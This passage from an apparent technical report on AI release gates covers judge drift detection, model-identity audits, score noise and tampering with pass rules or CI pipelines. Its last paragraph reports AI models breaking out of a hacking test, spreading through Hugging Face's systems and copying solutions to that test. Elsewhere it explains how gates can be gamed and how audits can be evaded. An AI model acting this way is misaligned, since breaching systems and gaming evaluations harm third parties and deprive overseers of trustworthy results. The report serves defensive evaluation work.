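The researchers then tried their thresholds on two upgrades they had not used to choose them. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 more lenient than its "flash" model. Neither scale had collapsed, and decisions differed 12.5% of the time between the GPT versions and 16.7% between the DeepSeek models, so the test indicated calibration for both upgrades.

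In the GPT result, the small anchor set underestimated the shift between versions. It gave 0.45, but the shift was 0.73 when both versions scored a pool of 220 proposals. The versions disagreed on 33% of decisions, and calibration only reduced this to 19%. The recommendation is also flawed because the researchers fixed thresholds for collapse and disagreement in advance but left the check on order out of this trial. The GPT pair would have failed that check, with an agreement of 0.85 between versions against 0.89 and 0.92 within them, so by the test's own logic the developer should have rescored everything.

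The researchers settled on the thresholds as conventions after seeing some of their data. Verdicts near a threshold are unreliable. When the anchor set was randomly redrawn, the gap between sound and flawed proposals exposed the collapsed Mistral judge only 51% of the time. The repeated score was a much better warning. About 24 anchors were enough for healthy judges, as long as the set included both sound and flawed items.

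If a gate needs only right-or-wrong verdicts, its anchor set should include many wrong answers. A random sample of 100 of the candidate's answers would contain about 17 wrong ones. If the old judge rejected every wrong answer and the new one accepts 12% of them, there is an 11% chance that the new judge would reject all 17 and appear as strict as the old one. With 36 wrong answers, that chance falls to 1%. The wrong answers should be plausible, since even a lenient judge will reject nonsense.

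### Blaming the judge or the model

Testing before an upgrade doesn't help if the developer never hears of the change. The only sign may be that scores start to drift, and a falling score can mean a worse model or a harsher judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a method to tell these apart for companies that monitor a live product with a judge:

1. Before monitoring starts, collect anchor items that people have scored. Have the judge score them all, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
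2. While the judge grades ordinary answers, slip in a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as one for every five items.
3. After each anchor, place a small imaginary bet that the gap has changed, and keep a running total of the winnings.
4. When the total reaches a set level, raise an alarm about the judge.
5. Run a similar betting process on the live answers to raise alarms about the product, and compare the times of the two alarms.

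The betting works as follows. Let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h the human score, both between 0 and 1. The rescaled gap is g = (y − h + 1)/2, which also lies between 0 and 1, and q is its average at the start. A bet that the judge has become harsher begins with a wealth of 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier anchors. A second bet, with the sign reversed, wins if the judge becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the bets are fair and the wealth has no tendency to grow. If the judge starts marking 0.10 lower, g falls by 0.05. With λ = 1, and ignoring noise, each anchor then multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and it passes 100 after 95 anchors.

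A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the wealth in a fair game of this kind has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100, however long the game lasts. Li's main test makes ten bets, one in each of two directions for each of five scoring criteria, so the chance of any false alarm about the judge is at most 10%. Statisticians call such a method anytime-valid because the team can look at the evidence after every item and stop at any point without weakening the guarantee.

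Ordinary significance tests lack this property. A z-test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, but rerunning it after each new result adds more chances of a false alarm. In Li's experiment, repeated z-tests raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

A worse product can't affect the anchors, whose text and human scores never change, but a changed judge affects both the anchors and the live scores. The rule for assigning blame therefore identifies the judge as the cause if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within a set number of items after it (300 in the version that worked best). If no anchor alarm has come by then, it identifies the product as the cause.

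Li tested this on chatbot answers and summaries, using 200 anchors and one anchor for every five items. Replacing one Gemini model with a slightly more lenient one triggered the judge alarm in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Telling the original judge to mark more strictly was a harder case, because the lower scores also triggered the product alarm. The rule still attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. When only the product got worse, the method detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries, and wrongly attributed it to the judge in two runs on each.

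This costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge grade every item. A cheap judge that grades everything accounts for about 13 percentage points of that, the expensive judge's sample of live answers for 30, and the anchors for 20. A simpler version costs 21% but misses most declines in the product.

The attribution fails if there are too few anchors. With 50 anchors, and one for every 20 items, the product alarm usually went off long before the anchors had provided enough evidence. In a simulation where only the judge had become harsher, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The attribution also becomes meaningless if the human labels go out of date, for example because the company has changed its idea of a good answer. A judge that changes on only one topic may go undetected, because the method pools all the anchors. If the judge and the product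 change together, the rule reports only the change in the judge. Both changed in half of the 120 strict-marking runs, so a correct verdict in those runs still left a real decline unreported until someone had dealt with the judge.

A release gate has less time to detect a changed judge than a live monitor does. The method typically needed about 500 items to detect the more lenient Gemini judge, half of the example gate's test. The developer can avoid this delay by grading all the anchors before the candidate's answers, and can also carry the accumulated wealth over from one gate run to the next. Evidence of small changes then builds up over several releases until it triggers an alarm, even if no single run would reveal them.

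### Checking which model is answering

Anchors show whether the grades have moved, but a hosted judge can change without its grades moving much, and the developer may want to know at once. A cheap way to detect such changes is to send the judge the same tiny prompt every hour. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its possible next words. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over several requests. The method could detect a single step of further training and would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, reveal these probabilities.

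For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues proposed another method in 2026, using prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. To find them, the tester sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the answers disappears. Both methods detect only changes, so neither will reveal that a provider was serving the wrong model from the first day.

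An identity audit checks whether the model behind an endpoint is the one the provider advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem formally. The auditor sends prompts, sees only the replies, and must decide whether they follow the same probability distribution as the advertised model's. A dishonest provider can make this harder by serving a quantized copy, which stores the same weights less precisely and is cheaper to run, or by sending only some of the requests to a cheaper model. It can also recognise likely test questions and answer those with the real model, or withhold word probabilities, which are the best evidence.

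These tactics defeated most of the checks that Cai and colleagues tried. Programs that can tell different models apart by their style with about 98% accuracy did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized copy. Asking a model for its name also failed, because the provider can instruct it to give another. A statistical comparison of replies became almost useless when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to a substitute model. Fixed anchors have a similar weakness, since a provider that recognises them can send them to the proper judge. The developer should make them look like ordinary grading requests and replace some from time to time.

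Even an honest provider rarely serves a model exactly as the auditor would. Providers choose their own temperature, discourage repeated words to different degrees and add standing instructions, often without documenting any of it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built their audit around this difficulty. It needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, so that the auditor can calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. For a reply of L tokens the score is

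z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprise of token t, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ is the average surprise to expect at that point if the claimed model is writing, and σₜ² is the variance. Genuine replies should score near zero, while replies from another model often contain words that the claimed model would hardly ever choose.

An honest provider's settings shift all the scores together, so the auditor finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero and then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the limit on this count, the auditor runs the real model under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations and makes the limit high enough that no more than 5% of audits fail under any of them.

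Mei and colleagues tested this audit on 26 endpoints serving two open models. They assumed the providers were honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short test of whether each endpoint applied the temperature setting. With 200 requests, no endpoint failed more than 6.9% of its audits. In simulations where a provider swapped the model for 10% of the requests, the audit detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

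The audit can flag providers for honest differences in how they run a model. One model's developer discourages repetition on its own service, and an audit calibrated without such settings flagged that developer for substitution 27% of the time. Another provider, which openly adds its own instructions, failed at least 79% of its audits even with the full calibration. Two earlier methods, calibrated to tolerate the same range of settings, caught none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. API-TAIL almost never caught the substitution when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform with long replies, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them swapped.

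The substitutions that are hardest to catch do the least harm to a release gate. If a provider sends a random 10% of grading requests to a substitute that accepts everything, the example candidate gains only about 17 answers marked correct on average, fewer than the 20 it needs to pass. Replacing the judge completely can do much more damage but is easier to catch. A more serious limitation is that outsiders can't run this audit on closed models, because they don't have the weights. Judges also tend to give short verdicts, and a one-word reply contains very little evidence of which model wrote it.

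Stronger checks are possible if the provider cooperates. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a trusted auditor prepare each model in advance so that it leaves a secret pattern of word choices in the summary of its reasoning. The pattern covers only the summary, so the verdict could still come from another model. Cai and colleagues think the most robust solution is hardware that can prove which model it ran, if providers are willing to offer it.

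### Keeping old and new grades comparable

The simplest protection is to use an open model as the judge and run it on the developer's own machines. The developer can then check the hash of the weights before each run, and nobody outside the company can change or replace them. The developer may have to accept a weaker judge than the best hosted one. If it uses a hosted judge, it should at least request a dated version instead of whichever model is newest, although the provider can still change how it serves that version.

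The developer should also hash the judge's prompt and settings, since the Mistral case shows that a small change in wording can alter the scale. This matters more as companies start to automate the wording. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects disagreement between a judge and human graders and then rewrites the judge's prompt. This is reasonable, because even an unchanged judge's scores can diverge from human ones on new kinds of cases. But the system's standard schedule allows six rewrites over 500 graded items, so a gate that used it could have up to seven different judges. Each new prompt needs its own version number and a separate test on the anchors.

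The settings include the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. However, their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and they had not saved the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from debate and how much from this rule. They recommend keeping every raw reply, recording how many the program could read, and stating what happens to the others.

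Before a switch, the old and new judges should grade the same saved answers. People then need to check only the answers on which the judges disagree. In the example gate there would be about 20 of them, all wrong answers that the new judge accepted. The reviewers should not know which judge accepted which answers. The saved answers should come from both weak and strong models, since Gemma's upgrade moved the two groups' scores in opposite directions. Asking the new judge several times and taking a majority vote does not replace this comparison. Yang and colleagues found that five votes from one small judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it repeated the same mistakes.

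Finally, the developer should regrade the current model's answers with the new judge before comparing it with any candidate. Suppose the current model has a true accuracy of 84%, so the old judge gave it 840. A candidate with a true accuracy of 83% gets about 850 from the new judge and looks like an improvement. But the new judge would give the current model about 859, which is higher than the candidate's score.

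Regrading doesn't correct a fixed pass mark, so a developer that still wants to require a true accuracy of 85% has to raise the mark to 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.85, or 86.8%. Both corrections assume that the judge accepts the same share of every model's wrong answers. Kleinkop and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family, so a new judge related to the candidate may accept more than 12% of the candidate's wrong answers and a smaller share of the current model's. The anchor set should therefore include wrong answers from both models.

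## Scores that change from run to run

A developer can keep the same questions, harness and judge model, test the same weights twice, and still get two different scores. In the example gate, the candidate usually gets about 830 answers right, but it can exceed the pass mark of 850 in a lucky run. This variation comes from the choice of questions, the randomness in the model's answers, the computers that run the model, and the software around it.

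### The luck of the questions

Suppose the 1,000 questions are a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true accuracy, is then

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the true accuracy and N the number of questions. For the candidate this is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000) = 0.0119, the swing of about 12 answers that gives it a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests it on five independent sets of 1,000 questions and accepts any pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The arithmetic is the same as for picking the luckiest of several candidates, but here there is only one model.

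The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as ten about one document, and a model that misreads the document may get several of them wrong. If the questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used 136 families of four closely related questions and found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within families for the 12 best models. At 0.20, a gate made of 250 such families would have a standard error of 15 answers, and the candidate would pass on about 10% of draws. With 100 groups of ten and the same correlation, it would pass on about 16%.

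### Answers that vary on the same questions

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Kelly and colleagues measured this on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They asked each of 18 models the same 544 questions six times. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The team then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models would do this 85.8% of the time on average.

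For a question that a model answers correctly c times out of n, the chance that k of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but its chance of being right on all four tries is 5/15, or 33%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on that measure came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

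The team kept only questions that at least one earlier model in a panel had got wrong, so models are probably less consistent on them than on an ordinary test. The choice of measure still matters when deciding whether to release a model. An average over single tries may be good enough for a writing assistant, whose users can ask again, but it is much less useful for judging whether a model will refuse a dangerous request from someone who keeps trying.

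Running the same questions again redraws the randomness in the answers but not the choice of questions. Let qᵢ be the candidate's chance of answering question i correctly. The variance of a single answer then has two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of qᵢ + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

A model's score varies because some questions are harder than others and because the model answers the same question inconsistently. Rerunning the same questions shows only the second source of variance. Suppose the candidate always gets 78% of the questions right, always gets 12% wrong, and has an even chance on the other 10%. Its average accuracy is 83%, so the total variance per question is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141. Inconsistent answers contribute 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or about 18% of the total. On a 1,000-question test, the number of correct answers typically varies by about 5 across reruns of the same questions and by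 about 12 across fresh sets.

If the candidate's expected score on this set is 830, five runs will almost certainly all fail. If the set happens to suit the candidate and the expected score is 845, each run has an 18% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five passes is 64%. Averaged over all the sets the developer might have drawn, the chance of at least one pass is about 11% for five runs on the same set, compared with 5% for a single run and 23% for five runs that each use a fresh set.

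Averaging the five runs barely improves precision. The standard error falls from 11.9 answers to 11.0, and no number of reruns would bring it below 10.8. A test with twice as many questions would have a standard error of 8.4 answers per 1,000.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. It explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The example gate's pass mark concerns generalized accuracy.

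The split between the two parts of the variance also differs from test to test. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table puzzles, their answers to any one question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. A developer therefore has to measure the split on its own test by asking each question several times. NIST also describes a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and often gives narrower error bars, but relies on more assumptions about the data.

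### Different answers at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, when it always picks the most probable next word and so should give the same answer each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

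A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its software adds numbers depends on the batch's size, which varies with how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of the model's calculations, which can change the word it picks when two are almost equally probable.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference wouldn't change the score from any sensible grader. In an agent's work, though, each step depends on the ones before, so one changed word can lead to a different command and a different result.

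To measure how much agents' scores vary between runs, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds (a scaffold is the prompts, tools and control logic that turn a model into an agent). A score could change by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

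SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If results vary independently from task to task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs means that inconsistency contributes an average of about 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125 to the variance of each task's result. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result can't be more than 0.25, so inconsistency between runs accounts for at least 45% of it, compared with 18% in the example above. Repeating agent runs therefore improves the measurement more than it would in that example, but it also gives someone hoping for a lucky score a better chance of getting one.

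### Memory, time limits and scaffolds

The programs an agent runs can run out of memory or time before they finish. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic reports that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of system errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended resources to no limits. System errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

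Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway, and scores changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that level, agents began to solve additional tasks because they could install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a full set of data-science tools, which uses up the memory under tight limits before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed, so a memory limit can favour one model over another. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, but did not measure this formally.

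Six percentage points would be 60 answers in the example gate, three times as many as the candidate needs. If the gate tests agents, someone who can edit the gate's memory settings may be able to make the candidate pass without changing the questions, the scorer or the pass rule, and the edit would look like routine maintenance.

The scaffold can matter even more. On the data company Snorkel AI's copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9% in the Terminus 2 scaffold and 65.8% in Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about the same in both, so no standard correction would make scores from the two scaffolds comparable.

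New versions of a test cause similar jumps. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, and pass rates rose most on tasks that agents had been failing because of outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold scored 12.1 points higher on version 2.1 than on version 2.0, according to Snorkel AI. A developer that tested the current model on the old version and the candidate on the new one could mistake a gain like that for an improvement in the model.

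Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried to remove such differences by running nine models on nine benchmarks with one standard harness. The project took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. Even so, most of its scores come from single runs, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. On its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a score of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so many of the gaps between models may be due to chance.

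The team also documented problems that a standard harness couldn't prevent. Some agents hit a provider's request limit and failed without reporting it, and the harness marked their answers wrong. One provider started serving a newer release of DeepSeek R1 at the same address on the day it came out. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

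Settings for how long a model reasons also cause confusion, because "high" means different things at different companies. More reasoning left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of Kapoor and colleagues' 36 comparisons. But on *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strict measure rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at the highest setting. The candidate and the current model therefore need to be tested at the same setting.

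Infrastructure faults sometimes change which questions count towards a score. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the test, enough to change a close decision if they were unusually hard or easy.

### Detecting a drop from the current model

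A gate often needs to know whether the candidate is worse than the current model. Comparing the two models on the same questions removes much of the noise, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. If the candidate fixes b answers and breaks c out of N, the standard error of the difference, counted in answers, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N)

For the earlier candidate that fixes 40 answers and breaks 30, the standard error of the difference is 8.4 answers. If two models of about 84% accuracy were each tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, it would be more than 16. The paired comparison is about as precise as separate tests with four times as many questions.

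The next step is to calculate the test's power, its chance of detecting a drop of a given size. The table assumes that the current model has a true accuracy of 84%, that the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that the models disagree on 7% of questions in a single run. In the last row, 5 of those 7 points come from toss-up questions and the other 2 from lasting differences between the models.

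| Test with 1,000 questions per model | Standard error, in answers | Chance of detecting a 1-point drop | Chance of detecting a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one run each | about 17 | 15% | 32% |
| Same questions, one run each | 8.4 | 33% | 77% |
| Same questions, five runs each | 5.5 | 57% | 98% |

Repeated runs are much more useful for comparing two models on the same questions than for checking one model against a fixed pass mark. In a comparison, the effect of which questions were chosen mostly cancels out, so most of the remaining noise comes from inconsistent answers, which averaging over runs reduces. With a single run of each model, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop would take about 4,300 questions. A gate that blocks a release only when the drop is statistically significant could easily let through one-point drops in several successive releases.

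Official guidance on these choices is still at an early stage. NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which it wrote for outside evaluators. The paper recommends calculating statistical power and choosing the number of questions and trials to balance power against cost. It says graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the most a model can do. A release gate usually has a different aim, so it should test each model with the prompts and settings it will have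 in the product.

### How noise protects a cheat

Random variation makes tampering hard to see. Suppose an insider changes ten of the candidate's wrong answers to right ones. The expected score rises from 830 to 840, and the chance of passing rises from 5% to about 21%. No single score would look suspicious, because chance alone often shifts the score by more than ten answers.

This variation also gives developers a plausible reason to rerun a failed test. A developer whose candidate fails with a score of 838 can blame a busy server, and may be right. But developers have little reason to rerun a test their candidate passed, so reruns can only turn failures into passes.

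Retrying individual wrong answers inflates the score more than rerunning the whole test. In the earlier example, about 50 of the candidate's 170 wrong answers are on toss-up questions. If the harness repeats every wrongly answered question once and keeps any correct reply, the candidate gains about 25 correct answers, and its average score becomes 855. A developer could do this by accident, with a retry rule that treats a wrong or unreadable answer as a technical failure.

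Finally, noise makes disputes over scores hard to settle. Suppose the developer reports a score of 852, and an auditor who repeats the test gets 834. In the toss-up example, two honest runs typically differ by about 7 answers, so a gap of 18 is suspicious but doesn't prove dishonesty. For agents as inconsistent as those that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, two honest runs of 1,000 tasks would typically differ by about 15, so the same gap would be almost no evidence of dishonesty. A dishonest developer can therefore blame chance, while an honest developer has no way to prove that the first score was real.

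### Making results repeatable

Deterministic inference, which means running a model so that the same input always gives exactly the same output, would settle many of these disputes. Thinking Machines rewrote three kinds of calculation so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 of the Feynman texts came out identical. The change made inference slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual method, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the team improved one of the calculations. The results are repeatable only on the same hardware and software versions, and a developer that uses a model through another company's service can't make that company adopt the method.

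If a test can be repeated exactly, an auditor can check the results by rerunning only part of it. If someone has altered 20 of the 1,000 recorded answers, a random check of 100 questions has an 88% chance of including at least one, and any mismatch is evidence that something changed. This works best for single questions and answers, because an agent's tools, files and web pages would also have to respond identically every time. If the product uses a higher temperature, the developer can keep that setting and record the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

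Deterministic inference doesn't make a score more accurate. A candidate that passes by luck will pass again on every repeat, and people may trust the result more because it never changes.

For agents, the developer also has to keep the computing environment the same from run to run. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and processing power, and stopping the task at a higher limit. The developer should choose the two amounts so that scores at each differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, setting the upper limit at three times the recommended resources cut system errors by almost two-thirds without significantly changing the score.

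Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the best models rarely or never reach. The drawback is that a stuck agent can occupy a machine all day. Users can now tell from the benchmark's version number what to do after an update. If the first number changes, they must run the models again. If the second changes, they must regrade the saved work, and if only the third changes, old results remain valid. An internal gate could use the same system. It should also run the candidate and the current model at the same time on the same kind of machine, so that a temporary slowdown affects both.

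The developer should fix the number of runs in advance and use the average score across all runs, never the best score. It should record every run, including those that crashed. The harness should use its own error codes to classify failures as technical or not before anyone grades the answer, and should allow a fixed number of retries before it counts the task as failed.

Repeated runs can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $13 for one evaluation on their cheapest benchmark and over $450 on their most expensive. They estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark would cost about $20,000, so five runs would cost about $100,000. A developer with a limited budget should spend it on new questions if the release gate has a fixed pass mark, but can get more from repeated runs if the gate compares two models.

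The last remedy is to let the gate return an inconclusive verdict when the score is too close to the pass mark. In the example gate, a one-sided 95% margin around 850 is about 19 answers. The candidate would pass with 869 or more, fail with 831 or fewer, and otherwise get an inconclusive verdict. A candidate with a true accuracy of 83% would pass less than 0.1% of the time, fail about 55% of the time, and get an inconclusive verdict the rest of the time.

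This protection also makes it harder for good candidates to pass. A candidate with a true accuracy of 86% deserves to pass but would do so only 22% of the time, and its other results would nearly always be inconclusive. The developer therefore needs a planned next step, such as a second test on 4,000 new questions, and should hold the candidate back until that step is finished. The larger test has a margin of 0.9 points, and the 86% candidate would pass it about 55% of the time. Because a second test gives a borderline candidate another chance to pass, the developer has to divide the 5% error allowance between the two stages, which makes each stage a little harder to pass than these figures indicate.

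## Changing the pass rule or going around the gate

Even an accurate score has to be compared with a pass mark, which the people who want a candidate to pass can often edit. Red Hat's 2026 guide to EvalHub tells developers to keep the evaluation settings, including the model's network address and the list of benchmarks to run, in a file in the project's own repository. When someone proposes a change to the project, the pipeline reads the proposed version of the file, so a developer can submit a weaker candidate together with an easier test, which the gate will apply.

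The arrangement gives the settings the same version history as the code and lets anyone look up which test went with which model.

The file can instead refer to a collection, a group of benchmarks whose thresholds are stored on the EvalHub server. The model team then can't lower a threshold by editing its own repository. But whoever manages the collection can change the thresholds for every later run, and the change won't appear in the project's history. EvalHub users can also create their own collections, so a developer could point the file at a more lenient one unless the server's permissions prevent it.

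### Turning a fail into a pass

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example gate fall into ten categories of 100. The candidate typically gets 86 right in each of nine categories but only 56 in the safety category, which adds up to the usual 830. The table shows what happens if someone changes the pass rule but not the answers.

| Change | Typical result | Chance that the candidate gets through |
|---|---|---|
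| None | 830 of 1,000, with 850 needed | 5% |
| Lower the pass mark from 85% to 82% | 830 of 1,000, with 820 needed | 81% |
| Remove the safety questions | 774 of 900, with 765 needed | 82% |
| Cut the weight of the safety questions to 0.3 | 85.0%, with 85% needed | 51% |
| Let the pipeline continue after a failed test | 830 of 1,000, ignored | 100% |
| Promote the candidate by hand | No test | 100% |

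A lower pass mark is easy to spot because a reviewer can see that the number changed. Removing a category is easier to excuse, because some test questions do go out of date. Reweighting is subtler than either, because the safety category stays in the results with its poor score but counts for less, so the overall score looks acceptable.

If the gate compares the candidate with the current model, someone can tamper with the baseline instead. Suppose the candidate has to match the current model's recorded score of 840, which it would do about 21% of the time. If someone replaces that record with an older version's score of 820, the chance rises to 81%, even though the candidate's score and the wording of the rule haven't changed. An engineer could make the same replacement by accident when restoring a backup.

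A baseline can also fall without any tampering. If the gate allows a drop of one percentage point and each new release becomes the next baseline, the score can fall ten points over ten releases while every comparison passes. A further limit tied to earlier releases, like the one in *The Frontier Must Grow*, prevents this.

Making the test optional takes even less work. GitHub and GitLab, two widely used code-hosting services, both have a one-line setting that lets a pipeline continue after a failed step. Engineers use it for tests that fail at random, so the line wouldn't look strange. On GitHub, a failed check blocks a change only if the repository's settings list that check as required, and an administrator can alter the list without editing any file.

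Some changes never reach the gate. Red Hat's sample pipeline for GitHub starts an evaluation only when a proposal touches the model folder, the prompts folder or the settings file. The pipeline's own file isn't on that list, so a proposal that only makes the evaluation optional wouldn't trigger it. A change to the code that finds documents for the model to read wouldn't trigger it either if that code is in another folder, although the change could affect the answers as much as a new prompt. A check on proposed changes also can't stop someone with direct access to the live servers from switching the model there. Procedures for emergency fixes and small experiments on live users often provide such access for good reasons.

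### How an intruder gets the same power

An outsider can make all these changes by taking over an account, but may also be able to make them by corrupting code that the pipeline uses. GitHub pipelines are usually built from actions, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people publish. Each action runs with the pipeline's own access, so someone who corrupts a popular one gets into thousands of pipelines at once.

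This happened in March 2025 to tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a proposal has changed. BeyondMachines reports that more than 23,000 organisations used it and that the attackers got in through a maintainer's bot account. They added code that searched the running job for secrets and printed them in the build log. According to SC Media, anyone with read access to a repository could also read its logs, so public projects exposed their secrets to anyone.

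The leaked secrets included access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys, according to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA thinks the compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, may have made this one possible. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* reports that StepSecurity, a security company, discovered the attack on 14 March, when its monitoring tool detected a pipeline contacting an unexpected network address. By the end of that day, most versions of the action were malicious, including old ones that developers had used safely for months.

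An attacker with a stolen write token could have edited a settings file such as Red Hat's. Corrupting the action's output would be even harder to notice. The action lists changed files, and many pipelines use such a list to decide which tests to run. A corrupted action could leave the model's files off the list so that the pipeline skips the evaluation. The tj-actions attackers are not known to have done either.

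LiteLLM, a tool that gives programs a common way to call models from many companies, rebuilt its pipeline after a security incident in 2026. Its chief executive, Dholakia, explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that testing and release now happen in different repositories, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach the release credentials. Tests run in isolated environments, and the company no longer uses long-lived credentials to publish to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. It also made the labels on some releases permanent, so nobody can attach an old version number to new code. These changes protect LiteLLM's own software, but separating testing from release would also suit a model gate, because a test job has to run a lot of outside code and doesn't need permission to release anything.

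The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the industry, reached evaluation data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as its own models, which had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and had copied solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

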